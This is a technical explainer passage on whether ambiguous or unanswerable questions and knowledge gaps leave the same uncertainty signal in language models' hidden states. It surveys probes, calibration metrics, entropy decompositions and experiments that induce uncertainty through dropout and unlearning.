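# Do unanswerable questions and knowledge gaps produce the same uncertainty signal in language models?

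## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give a wrong answer in the same assured tone as a right one. Researchers therefore look for signs of uncertainty inside the model, in the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and build detectors that turn those numbers into an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. A complication is that a model can be unsure for quite different reasons. Take three prompts:

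- "In which city was the chess grandmaster Ye Rongguang born?"
- "What is the capital of Georgia?"
- "Did the coin I just flipped land heads or tails?"

The first question has a settled answer, Wenzhou, but a small model may never have learned it. This is a *knowledge gap*, a clear question whose answer a particular model does not know. The second, from *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), is *ambiguous* because the answer is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state. A model may know both capitals. The third, adapted from *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026), is *unanswerable* because nothing in the prompt or in any training data determines a single correct answer.

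Suppose someone trains a detector only on prompts like the last two. If a model has one general internal state for "no reliable answer here", the detector should also flag the first prompt. If the three cases produce unrelated internal states, the detector will flag coin flips and double meanings but miss the question about Ye Rongguang.

### Why anyone would train on unanswerable questions

Confidence detectors are usually trained with supervision. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers, mark each response right or wrong, and train the detector to predict those marks. The training data must include wrong answers, preferably many, because a detector trained only on right answers learns to predict that every response is right.

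Strong models make such hard examples scarce. Hager and colleagues point to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written by domain experts, which they estimate cost around $120,000 for 398 questions. They also cite Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions on which the best models' accuracy rose from below 10 percent to over 60 percent within a year. Their baseline detector, trained only on easy questions, was unreliable on hard ones. When they applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on GPQA, the model got a quarter of the questions right and the detector's confidence was off by about 73 percentage points on average.

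Unanswerable questions are much cheaper to write. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid crowdworkers $10.50 an hour to write up to five unanswerable questions per paragraph, at about seven minutes a paragraph. That is roughly 25 cents to $1.25 a question, compared with about $300 for GPQA. A coin-flip question requires no research, and it will remain unanswerable however much models improve.

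*Artificial uncertainty* is uncertainty that researchers produce on purpose, by choosing the prompt or damaging the model, to get training data for a detector. Hager and colleagues tried both methods, though choosing prompts, in their case ambiguous questions, was the minor one. It is still unclear whether this easily produced data is the right data for training a detector.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

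The two standard terms are *epistemic* and *aleatoric* uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or training could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much the model learns, because the question does not determine a single answer. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, illustrate epistemic uncertainty with the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2, which is 5. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 6, a mistake that training on the right material would correct. Their examples of aleatoric uncertainty are a coin toss and tomorrow's temperature. Another survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), lists well-chosen examples in the prompt, in addition to training, as a remedy for missing knowledge.

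The temperature example is imperfect because part of the doubt comes from missing information. Someone with today's pressure charts will forecast better than someone without them. The coin in the third prompt has already landed, and the person looking at it has no doubt about the result, so that uncertainty also comes from missing information. Whether uncertainty counts as a knowledge gap therefore depends on which information one treats as available. For language models, a workable convention is to hold the prompt fixed and ask what more training would change. More training would supply Ye Rongguang's birthplace but not the result of the coin toss.

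The two can occur separately. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes a model that is epistemically confident, in that it knows the answer, but produces several valid responses because the question is ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that error prediction commonly treats all uncertainty as a sign of error, so a model that is uncertain between Tbilisi and Atlanta as the capital of Georgia gets a high error score even though either answer would be acceptable.

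*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses these terms differently. It calls a wrong answer "epistemic" if the model reasoned confidently and "aleatoric" if the model hedged or admitted ignorance. By this definition, a model that says it has never heard of Ye Rongguang and then guesses wrong has made an aleatoric error, which is close to the opposite of the standard meaning. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking how each one defines the terms.

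We also need a way to identify knowledge gaps. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) count a question as inside a model's knowledge if the model answers it correctly under greedy decoding, which means taking the most likely next word-piece at every step. They use only questions with clear-cut answers and call the test a heuristic, because other ways of generating text sometimes produce a correct answer that greedy decoding misses.

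### Reading a model's uncertainty from its hidden states

A language model handles text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, the *hidden state*. Chen and colleagues write the hidden state of token $n$ at layer $l$ as

$$h_n^{(l)} = f_\theta\left(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_n^{(l-1)}\right)$$

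where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Each vector depends on the previous layer's vectors for the same token and for everything before it, and on nothing that comes later. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and its vectors have 4,096 numbers each, so a question of twenty tokens leaves 640 vectors that one could examine.

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads some property from one of these vectors. The usual kind is linear and amounts to logistic regression:

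$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant, and $p$ is the probability that the property is present. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, not the language model, to make the loss $-y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$ small over the training examples, where $y = 1$ if the property is present and $y = 0$ if it is absent. The loss is larger for confident mistakes. If the property is absent, the loss is 2.3 for $p = 0.9$ and 0.69 for $p = 0.5$.

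The weights $w$ define a *direction* in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along it a given state lies. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, instead find a direction by taking the difference between the average hidden states of unanswerable and answerable questions. Researchers can also use a direction to experiment on the running model. *Steering* adds the direction to the hidden state, or subtracts it, to see how the output changes, for instance whether the model starts to *abstain* by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. *Erasure* removes the direction, or a larger subspace, until a linear probe can no longer detect the property.

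The meaning of $y$ differs between studies. In the main experiments of Hager and colleagues, it records whether the model answered correctly. For Lavi and colleagues, it records whether a passage contains enough information to answer the question. The formula is the same, but the first label varies from model to model, while the second depends only on the question and its passage, so it is the same for every model. *Transfer* means that a probe or direction found on one kind of data works on another kind without retraining. It is the only reason to expect labels for whether a passage is sufficient to help predict whether a model will answer correctly.

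The position at which a probe reads the hidden state also matters. It can read right after the question, before the model has produced anything, or at the last token of the finished answer. The early reading takes little compute and leaves time to act on the result, for example by looking the answer up. The late reading can draw on the answer itself, which helps if the answer is wrong in a recognisable way, but it introduces a confound. If the model has just replied that it cannot see the coin, that refusal is in its context, and the probe might detect the refusal rather than any underlying uncertainty.

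The choice of layer also matters. Chen and colleagues asked Llama-8B whether it could solve various school maths problems and computed its "yes" probability from every layer at several token positions. The value that best separated solvable from unsolvable problems came from layer 27, not from the final layer at the final token. So if a probe fails at one layer and token position, the signal may still be present at another.

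### Scoring a detector

Three scores recur in this literature, and they can give conflicting results. *AUROC* measures ranking: it is the chance that a detector gives higher confidence to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, measures how closely stated confidence matches the success rate. Answers are sorted into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so it reflects both ranking and calibration. Lower is better, and a detector that always reports 0.5 scores 0.25.

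Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets four right. Here are three imaginary detectors, with ECE computed over ten bins of equal width:

| Detector | Confidence on the 4 right answers | Confidence on the 6 wrong answers | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

B has half the Brier score of A and perfect calibration, but it is no better than A at identifying which answers are wrong. It only gives every answer lower confidence. C ranks every answer correctly but has the worst Brier score.

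Training on unanswerable questions could easily improve a detector's Brier score without improving its ranking. A detector trained on many such questions will assign lower confidence to everything, and on a hard test lower confidence is closer to the truth. Only better ranking would suggest that the detector picks up a signal of knowledge gaps, so AUROC matters more here than the Brier score, even where the Brier score is the headline result.

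### What "unanswerable" covers

There are different kinds of unanswerable questions. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) criticized past work for treating them as a single class, although a system might need to respond differently to different kinds. Research on uncertainty in language models relies on a few datasets, each built on its own idea of what makes a question unanswerable.

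Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, asked crowdworkers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 queries that people had typed into Google. When a query had several answers, the workers rewrote it once for each, with minimal changes, so that each version had only one answer. The resulting dataset is AmbigNQ. SQuAD 2.0, by Rajpurkar and colleagues, includes 53,775 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs that do not contain the answer but do contain something that looks like one. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and found that roughly a quarter rest on a false presupposition. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built SelfAware, which includes 1,032 questions from sites such as Quora that three annotators independently judged unanswerable.

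| Kind | Example | Dataset | Source of the uncertainty | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several readings | "How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career?" | AmbigNQ, by Min and colleagues | The name fits a father (69.5 sacks) and a son (91.5) | Asking which one the user means |
| Answer missing from the passage | "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" | SQuAD 2.0, by Rajpurkar and colleagues | The passage mentions the treaty without naming it | A passage that names it |
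| False presupposition | "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" | CREPE, by Yu and colleagues | Power plants do not store current | Correcting the assumption |
| Subjective, hypothetical or unsettled | "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" | SelfAware, by Yin and colleagues | The answer depends on taste, on the future or on an open debate | Time or research in some cases, nothing in others |

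A question can be unanswerable without its uncertainty being aleatoric. The 1937 treaty has a name, and a text that gives it would remove the uncertainty. Yin and colleagues raise this objection to questions like those in SQuAD 2.0 and built their dataset partly to avoid it. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) sorted 800 unanswerable questions by cause and likewise found factual ones that were unanswerable only because the search had failed to fetch a web page with the answer.

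An ambiguous question is aleatoric in the sense that no training will reveal which Georgia the user meant, although the user can clarify this in one more sentence. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides a clarifying question for each of 5,653 ambiguous questions. Yu and colleagues argue that a question with a false presupposition can be answered by correcting the presupposition. A model that knows how the power grid works need not be uncertain when a question presupposes something false about it.

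Even SelfAware, the closest of the four to pure aleatoric uncertainty, contains a mix of question types. Yin and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100 of its questions. They classed 27 percent as matters of personal preference, 25 percent as scientific questions without a consensus, 23 percent as philosophical and 15 percent as guesses about the future. The remaining 10 percent were maths problems with "too many variables". In their example, John earns 24 dollars and spends "3 or 5" a week, and the problem is to work out how long the money will last. This is really an ambiguous question with two computable answers, eight weeks or a little under five.

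Using these labels to train a detector poses a further problem, because they describe the question and can be quite wrong about the state of the model. One example from Lavi and colleagues pairs a question about when the NBA added the three-point line with a passage about a soccer league. The question is correctly labeled "unanswerable" given the passage, but any sizeable model can supply the year, 1979. An "ambiguous" label can be wrong about the model's state when the model has too little information. The Clay Matthews question is ambiguous only to a model with information about both men, and one with information about only the son will answer without any sign of uncertainty. Min and colleagues observe that annotators, too, often discovered an ambiguity only after reading Wikipedia.

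The ambiguity labels are themselves open to dispute. Lee and colleagues call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under one reading. "Where is the Colosseum?" is therefore unambiguous, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct. By this standard they reclassified 206 AmbigNQ questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous, including one about the location of the oldest bristlecone pine, whose answers were a peak, a state and a country. A probe trained on the old labels would partly learn to detect questions that can be answered at several levels of detail.

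The most awkward case is in the answerable half of SelfAware. For contrast with the unanswerable questions, Yin and colleagues added 2,337 ordinary factual questions, reasoning that models probably know the answers because Wikipedia contains them. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, got about 43 percent of them right, and the older models did far worse. Some of the misses may be SQuAD questions that make little sense without their paragraph, but many must be knowledge gaps, and all of them are labeled "answerable". A probe trained to tell the two halves of SelfAware apart therefore learns, if anything, to separate knowledge gaps from unanswerable questions.

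## What theory and sampled answers say about the difference

Dataset labels describe questions, so they can't settle what kind of uncertainty a model has. Probability theory offers a definition that takes the model into account. It starts from *entropy*, a measure of how widely a set of probabilities is spread over the possible answers $y$:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit. Certainty has an entropy of 0.

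Now imagine many models instead of one, all of which fit the training data about equally well. Averaging their predictions for a question $x$ gives one overall distribution. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the standard Bayesian way to split its entropy:

$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I[y; \theta \mid x]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of one plausible model and $p(\theta)$ for that model's weight. The aleatoric part is the expectation $\mathbb{E}$, which averages the entropies of the individual models. The epistemic part is the *mutual information* $I$, which measures how much one would learn about the answer by finding out which model is right. It is zero if all the models agree.

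The averaged prediction is 50/50 for each of these questions, but the split differs:

| Question | What the plausible models predict | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a fair coin land heads? | All give heads 50 percent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Will a loaded coin land heads, if its favoured side is unknown? | Half give heads 90 percent, half give 10 percent | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
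| Was Ye Rongguang born in Wenzhou or Hangzhou? | Half are sure of Wenzhou, half of Hangzhou | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Anyone who sees only the averaged output sees the same thing in every row. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove a general version of this. They define epistemic uncertainty as the distance between the model's distribution $p$ and the true distribution of answers $p^*$:

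$$\underbrace{CE(p^*, p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{KL(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

No formula that takes only the model's output distribution $p$ as input can determine the epistemic term, because the same $p$ is compatible with different values. If the true distribution is exactly $p$, the term is 0. If the only correct answer is the one to which $p$ gives the least probability, the term is at least $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of possible answers. For a 50/50 output, the two cases give 0 bits and 1 bit.

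### What a hidden state could add

Liang and colleagues explain that the model normalises its last hidden state, multiplies it by a fixed matrix and converts the result into next-token probabilities. The hidden state therefore carries at least as much information as the probabilities. If two states lead to the same output but belong to different kinds of uncertainty, a probe on the states could tell them apart, but no score computed from the output could.

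It is less clear how much extra information the hidden state holds in practice. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in its hidden state and more than 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so the complete list of next-token probabilities nearly determines the last hidden state, apart from its length. Most of the information loss comes from reducing that list to "50 percent Wenzhou, 50 percent Hangzhou".

Liang and colleagues measured how much hidden states help predict whether an answer is right. They trained probes on features of sampled answers and token probabilities, then added hidden states. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, this raised AUROC from 0.884 to 0.908 on the trivia set TriviaQA and from 0.929 to 0.965 on PopQA, another set of factual questions. For the two other models they tested, the gain was at most 0.008. But all these questions have settled answers, and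 for such questions the spread of outputs is already a decent guide to the model's ignorance. The experiment didn't measure how much hidden states help when questions about coin flips are mixed with questions about facts the model doesn't know.

Hidden states also differ because they encode the question itself, so a probe can separate questions about coin flips from questions about birthplaces by topic alone, without detecting uncertainty. A more informative experiment is to train a probe on one kind of question and test it on the other.

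### Problems with the decomposition

A deployed language model is a single set of weights. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, note that the standard methods for decomposing uncertainty require either a different training procedure or several separately trained models, which is rarely practical at this scale. As a substitute, they gave GPT-3.5 five different sets of worked examples in its prompt and treated each set as a different model. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty averaged 0.13 for both ambiguous and unambiguous questions, so it did not distinguish between them.

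A real ensemble can also be misleading. Tomov and colleagues describe one in which each member is certain of a different answer, but all the answers are equally correct. Mutual information is then at its maximum, even though the averaged prediction exactly matches the true distribution.

The weather and coin examples showed that whether uncertainty is labelled aleatoric or epistemic depends on which information counts as available. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, as reported by Liang and colleagues, hold more generally that the two kinds are defined only relative to a choice of inputs, outputs, hypotheses and data distribution. For example, adding pressure charts to the inputs of a weather forecast can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty.

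Changing the set of hypotheses can also change the type of uncertainty for the coin that has already landed. Every plausible model gives heads and tails a probability of 50% each, so the uncertainty is 1 bit aleatoric. If we instead treat "the coin shows heads" and "the coin shows tails" as two rival hypotheses, half of the hypotheses give heads a probability of 100% and half give tails 100%, as in the Ye Rongguang row. The uncertainty is then 1 bit epistemic, even though the coin, the prompt and the model are the same.

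If uncertainty counts as epistemic only when more training would reduce it, then uncertainty about a coin that has already landed is aleatoric again. Still, a probe that responds the same way to landed coins and unknown birthplaces is not necessarily wrong, since both are settled facts that the model cannot access. A coin that nobody has flipped yet would contrast more clearly with an unknown birthplace.

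### Feeding an earlier answer back

With only one model available, researchers vary something other than its weights. Yadkori and colleagues proposed *iterative prompting* in 2024, which varies what the model has been told about the answer. As Tomov and colleagues describe and implement it, the procedure runs roughly like this:

1. Ask the question several times and collect the answers.
2. Ask again with one of those answers placed in front of the question as "a possible answer".
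3. Read off how probable each answer has become, and repeat with the other collected answers.
4. Compute how strongly the later answer depends on the earlier one.

For a single earlier answer $A_1$ and a later answer $A_2$, the dependence is

$$I(A_1; A_2) = \sum_{a_1, a_2} p(a_1)\, p(a_2 \mid a_1) \log_2 \frac{p(a_2 \mid a_1)}{p(a_2)}$$

Seeing a wrong answer should not change the answer of a model with firm knowledge, but it should sway a model that is guessing. An ideal reasoner stays at 50/50 on the fair coin whatever the earlier guess was, which gives a score of 0 bits. On the birthplace question, "Wenzhou" in the prompt makes it certain of Wenzhou, which gives 1 bit. For the loaded coin, an earlier "heads" raises the probability of heads to 0.82, which gives 0.32 bits. That is less than the 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty in the table because one toss reveals only part of the information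 about the coin.

Tomov and colleagues object that the method makes unrealistic assumptions about how models treat misleading text in the prompt. The method will find a knowledge gap in a model that copies whatever it is shown, even if the model has learned the relevant facts, and will miss the gap in a model that holds firmly to a false answer. It can also misread responses to ambiguous questions. If the prompt offers "Atlanta" as a possible capital of Georgia, a sensible model will interpret "Georgia" as the US state and answer accordingly, but the method would count this as missing knowledge.

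### Clarifying the question

Hou and colleagues vary the question instead. A language model first writes several clarifications $C$ of the question $X$, for example "Georgia refers to the country" and "Georgia refers to the US state". The model under test then answers each clarified version ten times, and a language model groups answers that mean the same thing. Averaging over the clarified versions gives a distribution $q(Y \mid X)$, whose entropy splits as follows:

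$$H(q(Y \mid X)) = I(Y; C \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_{q(C \mid X)}\big[H(q(Y \mid X \oplus C))\big]$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that the clarification is appended to the question. This is the Bayesian formula with clarifications in place of models, but its two terms swap meanings. Disagreement between clarified versions counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and the uncertainty that remains within each version counts as epistemic.

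Applied to the three prompts from the start, with a model that splits 50/50 on each, the two methods should give these results:

| Question | Bayesian split (aleatoric, epistemic) | Clarification split (aleatoric, epistemic) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Georgia, both capitals known | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Birthplace of Ye Rongguang, unknown | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Result of a coin flip | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The method wrongly counts the coin flip's uncertainty as epistemic because the question has nothing to clarify. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they assume ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, and they warn that the uncertainty left over after clarification doesn't match the usual meaning of "epistemic". Because the method only separates ambiguity from everything else, it groups coin flips with knowledge gaps.

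The method detects ambiguity fairly well. On 200 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-3.5 answering and GPT-4 writing the clarifications, the aleatoric score separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.717. *Semantic entropy*, the entropy of the sampled answers after grouping them by meaning, reached 0.549. When human annotators wrote the clarifications, the method reached 0.898, so most of the difficulty lies in finding the possible readings.

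*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that sampled answers are an indirect and sometimes misleading way to measure ambiguity. It instead estimates ambiguity from the plausible interpretations alone, without having the model answer them. This also reduces computation, a concern that *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) raises for medical questions, where users cannot wait for dozens of model runs.

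The wording of sampled answers can also help distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. The proof that one distribution cannot separate them treats answers as anonymous labels, but "Tbilisi" and "Atlanta" suggest two readings of a question, while "Wenzhou" and "Hangzhou" do not. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tests this by sampling ten answers per question and attributing their disagreement to ambiguity, a knowledge gap or both. Clarifying the question reduced uncertainty most when the disagreement was attributed to ambiguity and least when it was attributed to a knowledge gap. The reported reductions for ambiguity range from 28 to 67 percent, so much of the uncertainty often remained even in those cases.

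### What happens when several answers are right

Tomov and colleagues ran the most thorough of these tests. They needed questions with several correct answers and a true probability for each, so they reworded existing questions to ask for exactly one answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" They based the probabilities on how often Wikipedia states each fact. For the fire triangle, heat came up 31 times, fuel 32 times and oxygen 25 times, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. This produced two datasets, MAQA\* with 468 questions and AmbigQA\* with 2,553. In this study, "ambiguity" means that a question has several correct answers that no clarification would narrow down, not that it has several readings.

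They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each score below is the chance of ranking a question with more epistemic uncertainty above one with less, so 0.5 is guessing. The ranges cover all six models, except that the ensemble combines three models at a time:

| Uncertainty score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | AmbigQA\* | MAQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
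| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.49–0.56 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.56–0.66 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Disagreement in the ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Linear probe on the question's last token | 0.65–0.75 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.57–0.65 |
| Small neural network on the same hidden state | 0.69–0.80 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.56–0.64 |

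Uncertainty scores that work well on trivia perform close to chance on ambiguous questions. This includes iterative prompting, which Yadkori and colleagues built for questions with several answers. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the scores even indicate more uncertainty when the model is closer to correct. If three answers are equally correct, a model should spread its probability over all three, so being sure of one is a mistake.

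Tomov and colleagues conclude that hidden states capture nothing beyond the output distribution, but their results weakly hint that hidden states hold something extra. On MAQA\* the linear probe had the best score for every model, with one tie. When they trained probes to predict only whether epistemic uncertainty exceeds 1 bit, the linear probe on Gemma 3 12B reached an AUROC of 0.69 on MAQA\*, against 0.56 for semantic entropy. The evidence is weak because the linear probe scored lower than semantic entropy on AmbigQA\*, 0.64 to 0.75, and because the probes learned from labelled examples while semantic entropy had none.

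This test's definition of epistemic uncertainty is also somewhat questionable. Take a model that knows all three parts of the fire triangle but always answers "oxygen". By the study's formula, which gives missing answers a probability of 0.01, it has about 3.1 bits of epistemic uncertainty, well over the 1-bit threshold. Most people would say it has no knowledge gap. This matters in practice because the instruction-tuned models gave a single answer to most questions, even those with several correct ones. The same tendency complicates the theory's fair-coin example. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney and Wails) examines whether token probabilities match the true odds in chance scenarios, and a chat model that nearly always picks heads would fail that test.

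Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues explain that small models often know none of the answers and guess, so wide variation in their answers indicates ignorance. A larger model's answers more often vary because the question has several correct ones.

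Questions with several readings affect uncertainty scores differently from questions with several correct answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that having several correct answers raises uncertainty scores towards those of wrong answers, whereas an underspecified question leaves them lower than those of wrong answers. The model settles on one reading and answers it with confidence. *MAQA* (2024) reports a compatible pattern, with a much larger drop in AUROC for multi-answer questions than for the ambiguous ones in AmbigQA. This makes it harder to create uncertainty on purpose with an ambiguous prompt. A model asked for the capital of Georgia, for example, may answer "Tbilisi" every time and show no uncertainty.

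*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* reports that adding an ambiguity signal to uncertainty scores improved error prediction across all the models, datasets and scores tested. This suggests that the scores alone don't fully separate the two sources of uncertainty.

### Four meanings of "same signal"

The claim that unanswerable questions and knowledge gaps produce the same signal can mean at least four things. The weakest is *same output spread*, where both make sampled answers vary to a similar degree. The fair coin and unknown birthplace examples are constructed to meet this standard, but similar spread is not evidence about what happens inside the model.

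*Probe transfer* requires that a probe trained on unanswerable questions also ranks a model's right and wrong answers to clear questions better than chance. This is enough for someone building a detector, but a probe can transfer without detecting uncertainty. If unanswerable questions and hard factual questions both tend to contain unusual words, a probe that has learned to spot unusual words will transfer.

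A *shared direction* means that probes trained separately on the two kinds of data end up with weights that point the same way. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$:

$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\|w_1\| \, \|w_2\|}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so a value of 0.2 would be far from chance. The directions would still be mostly different, since only 4 percent of the squared length of one vector would lie along the other. Probes can transfer even when the cosine between them is low. If uncertainty shifts the hidden state along several directions at once, two probes can detect different ones and each still work on the other's data.

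The strongest meaning is *same causal role*, where the model uses the direction in the same way for both kinds of question. Steering along the direction should then change how often the model abstains on both coin flips and unknown birthplaces, and erasing it should disrupt abstention on both. Probe accuracy cannot establish this, because a probe may detect a property that later layers don't use. Steering can also mislead, because a direction that merely triggers the words "I don't know" would raise abstention on every question, including those the model can answer.

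## The direct test: training on ambiguous questions, testing on hard ones

Researchers have directly tested only one of these four meanings, probe transfer. In May 2026, Hager and colleagues trained probes to recognise ambiguous questions, then used them to predict whether a model's answers to hard science questions were right. This test is in an appendix. In the main experiments, which are a useful comparison, the researchers keep the questions clear but damage the model until it gets some of them wrong.

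### The models, the questions and the probes

The study used three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. The easy questions came from SciQ, a set of school-level science questions, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. The hard questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 GPQA questions with four options each, and from the science, technology, engineering and maths part of MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions with up to ten options.

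Hager and colleagues prompted the models to reason concisely and then give a final answer. They trained one probe on the model's hidden state before it wrote anything and another on its hidden state after it finished. Three models, two hard tests and two probe positions made twelve settings.

The *base probe*, the baseline detector, was trained only on easy questions, so it had few mistakes to learn from. The models got 93 to 98 percent right on ARC-Easy, another set of school science questions, which Hager and colleagues consider about as easy as the training data. At that rate, the models would get only about 20 to 70 of the 1,000 questions used to train a probe wrong.

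### Damaging a model to make it uncertain

*Dropout* sets a random share $p$ of the numbers in a layer to zero and scales up the rest, so that the average stays the same:

$$\tilde{a}_i = \frac{m_i\, a_i}{1-p}$$

Here $a_i$ is one of the numbers, and $m_i$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. Engineers normally use dropout while training a network, to stop it from relying too much on a few numbers. Hager and colleagues instead switched it on while a trained model was answering easy questions, with $p$ set to 0.16 for Llama, 0.14 for Phi-4 and 0.10 for Gemma. This made the model get some questions wrong that it would normally get right. They trained a probe to recognise these mistakes, then applied it to the model with dropout switched off.

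Dropout can also substitute for the ensembles in the Bayesian formula, and it takes less compute. Each random pattern of zeros produces a slightly different model, and in 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed using the disagreement between these models as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

*Unlearning* changes the model's weights. Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss $\ell$ on a correct answer. Gradient ascent, the version of unlearning in the main experiments, increases it:

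$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x, y; \theta_t)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is its correct answer, and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Over many steps, the correct answer becomes less probable. Training changed all of Llama's weights over 1,000 steps. For Gemma and Phi-4, it ran for 600 steps and changed only a small set of added weights, using LoRA, a technique that needs fewer computing resources.

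Both methods aim at epistemic uncertainty. The question has a settled answer that the original model usually knows, and the damage makes that answer harder for the model to produce. The damaged model is somewhat like a small model that never learned where Ye Rongguang was born.

The results depended on which layers Hager and colleagues damaged with dropout. When they applied it to the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, a probe applied before the answer had a Brier score of 0.267 for Llama on GPQA. The score was 0.550 when they applied dropout to the layers that process each token separately. They suggest that noise added earlier resembles real uncertainty more closely because the rest of the model then processes it normally.

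They also compared gradient ascent with two other unlearning methods on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Negative Preference Optimization, which penalises the model for giving the unwanted answers more probability than the original model did, produced worse ranking and calibration than the base probe. Representation Misdirection Unlearning, which pushes hidden states in a random direction, improved calibration but left ranking about the same. Gradient ascent improved both, raising AUROC from 0.687 to 0.748. But half the test questions came from GPQA and the other half were easy science questions, so a probe could do well just by telling the two sets apart.

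Hager and colleagues chose how much to damage the model without using hard questions. They picked the dropout rate or number of unlearning steps whose probe gave the most varied predictions on 500 easy questions. They did use hard questions to choose the unlearning method, since the comparison on the smaller model included 200 questions from GPQA.

### Training on ambiguity instead

In their ambiguity experiment, Hager and colleagues use 1,000 questions from AmbigNQ, with their ambiguity labels, as training data. The experiment contains no coin flips, although they introduce it with the coin-flip question.

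The probe is trained on undamaged models to separate ambiguous from unambiguous questions, without using whether the models answer correctly. Its output is then used as a confidence score on GPQA and MMLU-Pro. If ambiguity and missing knowledge produce the same internal signal, the probe should classify the questions a model gets wrong as ambiguous.

The table compares the resulting Brier scores. Hager and colleagues report the number of improvements, and the other two columns are arithmetic from their results tables:

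| Probe trained on | Settings where it beats the base probe | Mean Brier score | Settings below 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions (base) | – | 0.46 | 1 of 12 |
| Easy questions, model under dropout | 11 of 12 | 0.32 | 4 of 12 |
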